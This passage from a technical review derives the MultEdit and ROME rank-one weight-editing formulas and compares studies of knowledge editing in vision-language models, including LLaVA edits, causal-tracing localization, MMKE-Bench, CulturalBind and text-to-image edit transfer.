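$$D\,(kk^{\top} + \lambda I) = (z - W_0 k)\,k^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since $k^{\top}(kk^{\top} + \lambda I) = (k^{\top}k + \lambda)\,k^{\top}$, the equation holds when $D$ is the right-hand side divided by $\lambda + k^{\top}k$. The edited matrix is therefore

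$$W = W_0 + \frac{(z - W_0 k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda + k^{\top}k}$$

This is also a rank-one update. Basu and colleagues write it with a matrix inverse, but the result is the same. For the edited key, the output moves a fraction $k^{\top}k/(\lambda + k^{\top}k)$ of the way from the old value to $z$. For any other key $q$, it changes by

$$(z - W_0 k)\,\frac{k^{\top}q}{\lambda + k^{\top}k}$$

so the output for a key that closely resembles $k$ changes almost as much as the output for $k$, and the output for a key at right angles to $k$ doesn't change at all.

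Suppose keys have two entries and values have one, so the matrix is a single row. Let $W_0 = (1, 0)$, $k = (2, 1)$ and $z = 7$. The old output for $k$ is 2, so the edit has to raise it by 5. Since $k^{\top}k = 5$ and Basu and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.01$, MultEdit adds $5/5.01$ times $(2, 1)$ to the row.

ROME's update also depends on the keys the model normally uses. Suppose their first entry is typically four times as large as their second, and the two are uncorrelated, so that $C$ has 16 and 1 on its diagonal (up to a common factor) and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k = (0.125, 1)$, the denominator is 1.25, and ROME adds $(0.5, 4)$ to the row.

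| | Matrix | Output for the edited key (2, 1) | Output for (1, 0), a common direction | Output for (0, 1), a rare direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| MultEdit | (3.00, 1.00) | 6.99 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| ROME | (1.5, 4) | 7 | 1.5 | 4 |

ROME meets the target exactly, while MultEdit falls slightly short. MultEdit changes the weights less, but it triples the output in the direction that most keys share. ROME puts most of the change in the rare direction, where it affects fewer of the stored facts. If all directions were equally common, the two updates would differ only in $\lambda$.

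### What MultEdit corrected in LLaVA

Basu and colleagues first edited LLaVA on about 450 questions it had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people, brands and companies. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 for paraphrases of the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions about images fell by 1.5 points.

Basu and colleagues then added facts about rare landmarks from the Encyclopedic VQA dataset, with questions such as "In which country is this island located?" After editing, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.83, and 0.79 for paraphrases, while accuracy elsewhere fell by 1.4 points. MultEdit did better than two kinds of fine-tuning, but they didn't compare it with ROME.

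They also didn't test the edits on new photographs of the same landmark or on text-only questions about it. It's therefore unknown whether correcting LLaVA's answer for one photograph of the Space Needle would also correct its answer for a photograph taken at night, or its answer to "Which city is the Space Needle in?" That question contains the name instead of "this building", so it may produce quite a different key, and the edit would then have little effect.

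The edit may also change the model's answers about other images. Two of the landmark questions that Basu and colleagues show have the same wording, "In which country is this house located?", but different photographs. Their test of side effects used general-knowledge questions and questions about film directors, so an edit that made the model name the same country for every house could pass it. Tests of text-only editing often include similar subjects, such as checking that a fact about Marseille is intact after an edit to the corresponding fact about Paris.

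This risk depends on how much the key at "house" reflects the photograph. In the two-entry example, suppose another photograph gives the key $(2, 0.9)$ instead of $(2, 1)$. The edit raises its output from 2 to 6.89, almost as much as it raises the output for the edited photograph. MultEdit worked best in layer 2, where little information from the image may have reached "house". In Palacios and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B did nearly as well as usual when its text couldn't attend to the image in the first six layers. The keys for two houses in layer 2 could therefore be very similar. Asking the edited model about a second house would show whether they are similar enough to cause errors.

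### Editing the layer that tracing identifies

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested in text-only models whether tracing shows where to edit. Meng and colleagues had found that, averaged over many facts, tracing effects were largest in a certain range of layers, and that editing worked well there. But these averages can agree even if tracing doesn't predict the best layer to edit for any particular fact. If tracing did predict this, and one building's city traced to layer 3 and another's to layer 18, the two edits should work best in different layers.

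Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLPs, five layers at a time, and used ROME to replace it with a false one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8, for a score of 0.875.

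Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. ROME's average score was nevertheless 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

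They also used regression to predict how well each edit worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance. Adding the fact's tracing effect at that layer raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. Because ROME succeeded at almost every layer except layer 28, most of the variance probably comes from that layer, and tracing had little left to explain in the others. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, two forms of fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

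The link with tracing was clearest when the model was fine-tuned to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject's name. This task copies the conditions of causal tracing but has little practical use, and even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Tracing shows where a run carries the information behind an answer, which differs from where a change to the weights would best alter the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing also helped identify the last token of the subject as important, and on average ROME works better there than at other tokens.

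### What MultEdit's layer comparison adds

Basu and colleagues found that editing the early layers, which their causal traces had identified, worked better than editing the middle or late layers. They note that edits in the other layers still had a considerable effect, as Hase and colleagues had seen in text-only models.

Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, so this comparison doesn't refute them. The dispute is over whether the trace for a particular question helps to choose the layer for that question. Basu and colleagues average over questions, so their curve could look the same even if individual traces were unrelated to editing success. To test this, they would need to trace each question, edit at every layer, and check whether the trace predicts the best layer better than always choosing layer 2 does.

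Early edits could also work better than late ones regardless of where the model stores the city. MultEdit changes the MLP's output at "building", but the model produces its answer at the last token, which the change can reach only through attention. In Basu and colleagues' measurements, attention from the phrase to the last token contributes most in layers 16 and 17. An edit at "building" in layer 2 can reach the last token through those layers, while one in layer 25 comes too late.

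The search for $z$ raises a similar problem. It finds a vector that leads LLaVA to answer "Seattle" when layer 2 outputs it at "building". This vector can act like an extra word in the prompt, so its success shows that layer 2 is a convenient place to insert an answer, but the model could still store the Space Needle's city in layer 15.

### Editing text and images together

Several benchmarks test whether an edit reaches beyond the picture and question used to make it. MC-MKE, from 2024, represents knowledge as visual and textual triples and tests whether edits to either kind carry over, according to Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. VLKEB, also from 2024, soon became too easy. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MMKE-Bench* that simple fine-tuning of LLaVA scored 99.59% on VLKEB's edited questions,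 99.43% on paraphrases and 95.48% on new images.

Du and colleagues made the task harder by replacing single facts with short descriptions. Their benchmark has 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images, and covers three kinds of edits. Entity edits pair a description with another entity's picture and change some of the facts in the description. For example, a text about the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović comes with a picture of Wayne Rooney and a false nationality. Edits to visual meanings change what a referee's gesture looks like and what it signals. Edits to personal knowledge add details about a user's pets or favorite singers.

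They tested the edited content with text-only questions, questions about the image used in the edit, and questions about a new image. They also measured portability, which is whether the model can use the new content to answer a related question. For example, after an edit changes who designed the Eiffel Tower, they might ask when the designer was born. The table shows the percentage of answer tokens that LLaVA-1.5 got correct, averaged over the three kinds of edits.

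| Method | What it changes | Text-only question | Edited image | New image | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the connector | Connector weights | 35.7 | 43.4 | 41.4 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuning the language model | Last backbone layer | 53.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 22.9 |
| MEND | Weights, through a trained editing network | 47.8 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 26.5 |
| SERAC | Nothing in the model; keeps edits in a separate memory | 35.7 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 24.9 |
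| IKE | Nothing in the model; adds examples to the prompt | 67.6 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 33.4 |

The connector processes only images, so changing it can't affect answers to text-only questions. The 35.7% in its row is therefore the unedited model's score. SERAC scores the same, so it hardly improved the model's text answers. Fine-tuning the backbone raised the text score by about 18 points, and MEND by about 12.

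For gestures and other visual meanings, fine-tuning the connector brought the score on questions about the edited image to 51.4% but left the score on text-only questions at 28.9%. Such an edit can change how the model interprets an image, but it does not change the facts stored in the backbone.

The similar scores for edited and new images are encouraging, but they don't show that an edit made in one modality carries over to the other, because each edit combines an image with a description. The low portability scores are hard to interpret too, because the questions require additional steps. To apply a changed gesture, for instance, the model may have to find the right referee in a combined picture and name the color of his shirt. The comparison also leaves out the unedited model's scores on these questions.

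Du and colleagues also tested KE, an older method, but they did not test ROME or MEMIT. Their benchmark therefore provides no evidence about edits to MLP layers chosen by causal tracing.

### Correcting what a model recognises

Nikandrou and colleagues studied a more practical kind of edit. Their benchmark, CulturalBind, has 3,216 images of 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other cultural concepts from 14 regions. Models can often describe a concept from its name but can't recognise it in an image. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly described 67.7% of the concepts from their names but scored only 34.9% on identifying them in images. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 77.4% and 36.3%.

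They collected each model's recognition errors and corrected them one at a time. For a photograph of a nadaswaram, a wind instrument, the edit teaches the model to answer "nadaswaram". They then tested the edit on another photograph of the instrument and measured two kinds of portability. For image portability, the model sees the original photograph and must give a fact about the instrument, such as the region where people play it at weddings. For text portability, the model gets only the name and must say what the instrument looks like. The table gives the scores, in percent, for 864 errors by Qwen3-VL-8B, whose backbone has 36 layers.

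| Method | Where it acts | Edited image | New image | Text portability | Image portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the connector | Before the backbone | 98.7 | 22.6 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| Fine-tuning the language model | MLP in layer 36 | 100.0 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| MEND | MLP in layer 36 | 93.1 | 85.9 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | Stored replacement output in layer 28 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 21.3 | 17.0 |
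| WISE (text-based) | Extra copy of an MLP matrix in layer 26 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 17.3 | 14.2 |
| IKE | Examples in the prompt | 96.8 | 96.4 | 20.7 | 23.2 |

Single corrections work on the image used for the edit, but methods differ widely in how well their corrections carry over to new images. GRACE uses its replacement only when the model's internal state is very close to the stored one, so it mostly memorises the original image. Fine-tuning the connector has a similar weakness. Corrections made with MEND and WISE carry over well, although WISE often changes answers about unrelated images too.

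Portability stayed between about 7% and 28% for all methods in the three edited models. For text portability, the connector row again gives the unedited score, because text-only questions don't use the connector. That score is 21.3% here, 15.7% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 22.0% in Gemma-3-12B. No other method scored higher than its model's unedited score, except IKE in Qwen3-VL-4B, by 0.1 points.

But text portability is a demanding test for these edits. The edit trains the model only to produce the name "nadaswaram" for a photograph, and the name doesn't convey that the instrument has a wooden body and a flaring bell. A person could notice these features in the photograph and remember them. The editing methods apparently don't store what the picture shows, which is a different problem from failing to retrieve a fact already stored in the model.

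Image portability tests recall more directly. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 39.7% on the factual questions when it saw the photograph and also read the concept's name. If a correction let the model use everything it knows about a nadaswaram, the model's score should move toward this figure, although it may know less about concepts it failed to recognise. The best method reached only 23.2%. In a sample of answers, editing corrected 35, damaged 21 and left 366 the same.

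Nikandrou and colleagues suggest a possible explanation in the two-step recall problem, in which a model identifies the entity too late to use the layers that recall facts about it. Most of their editors change the second half of the backbone. The problem is almost unavoidable for editors that change the last layer, layer 36, because no MLP or attention layer follows it. Correcting the entity's identity there can affect the next word but can't help the model look up a fact before it produces that word.

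Fine-tuning the connector avoids this problem, and it scored 2 to 5 points higher on image portability than fine-tuning the last layer. This could mean that earlier edits are better for recall, or only that fine-tuning the connector does less damage to facts in the backbone, as the text scores suggest. An edit to an early MLP in the backbone would be a better test, but Nikandrou and colleagues searched only middle and late layers for GRACE and WISE. They didn't test ROME or MEMIT, which normally edit earlier layers.

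Performance also dropped sharply by the 50th successive edit. After the whole sequence, fine-tuning the last layer of Qwen3-VL-4B was 54.4% accurate on the most recent quarter of the edits but only 19.2% on the oldest. Basu and colleagues don't report how MultEdit performs when one model has to keep many corrections.

### Text edits in models that generate images

In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, close relatives of ROME that all change MLP weights, to edit three models that produce both text and images. They edited layers 4 to 8 in Ovis-U1 and layers 6 to 10 in BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2, choosing these layers based on Meng and colleagues' findings in text-only models.

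An edit might change the model's statement about the color of apples from red to blue. Gao and colleagues then ask for a picture of an apple without mentioning a color, and another model judges whether the apple is blue. They made 2,971 such edits, 964 to visible attributes and 2,007 to relations such as a person's occupation. They also tried having the edited model write out its information about the subject before generating the picture. For each model, the table shows percentage scores for the editor with the best direct image score.

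| Model | Editor | Text answer changed | Image shows the new fact | New fact stated in the written reasoning | Image after reasoning shows the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | PMET | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | PMET | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | AlphaEdit | 76.4 | 11.5 | 58.9 | 17.9 |

Without the written reasoning, the image score is between about an eighth and a quarter of the text score. MEMIT gave similar ratios, though both scores were lower. The ratio only approximates the share of edits that carry over to images, since some pictures might have matched the new fact without any edit. Some facts are also hard to show. A picture of a painting rarely reveals who made it, and Gao and colleagues found that edits to a work's creator were among the least visible.

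Part of the loss occurs before image generation. The text score counts only the first token of the answer to the exact prompt used for the edit. For attribute edits, the score fell by roughly 70% when the prompt placed the object in a realistic scene, though it still named the object and the attribute. These edits often fail when only the wording changes, so the switch from text to images doesn't fully explain why they fail to carry over to pictures.

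The written reasoning helps separate the two problems. BLIP3o-4B stated the new fact in 53.2% of cases, but its image score barely rose, so its main obstacle seems to be carrying the fact from the text into the picture. Ovis-U1's image score nearly tripled, so many edits had been available to the model without affecting its pictures.

To find the obstacle, Gao and colleagues measured the vectors that each language model passes to its image generator. In 100 cases with PMET, the edit alone changed the average direction of these vectors by a cosine distance of only 0.018 to 0.031. With the written reasoning, the distance was 0.154 in Ovis-U1, 0.092 in OmniGen2 and 0.064 in BLIP3o-4B. They conclude that an edit can be strong enough to change a word but too weak or misdirected to change a picture. But added text would change these vectors even if it didn't contain the new fact. Repeating the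 measurement with reasoning from the unedited model would show how much of the increase comes from the edit.

### From an edited name to a photograph

These models generate pictures from text, whereas the tracing studies concern models that take a picture and produce text. An equivalent test for the traced models would use ROME to make the model associate the name "Space Needle" with Paris, then show it a photograph of the tower and ask which city it is in.

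ROME's formula gives a condition for success. If the photograph produces a key $q$ at some position in the edited layer, the MLP's output there changes by the following fraction of the full edit:

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}q}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

A visual token or the word "building" therefore triggers the edit only if its key resembles the key at "Needle" in that layer. If the two-step explanation of failed recall is right, this resemblance should be weak in the early layers of LLaVA, and an edit there should leave most answers about photographs unchanged. Such an edit should carry over better in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where information about the pictured object reaches the question's tokens much earlier. The tests of MultEdit, MMKE-Bench and CulturalBind can't confirm or refute this, because none includes an edit made with ROME or MEMIT.
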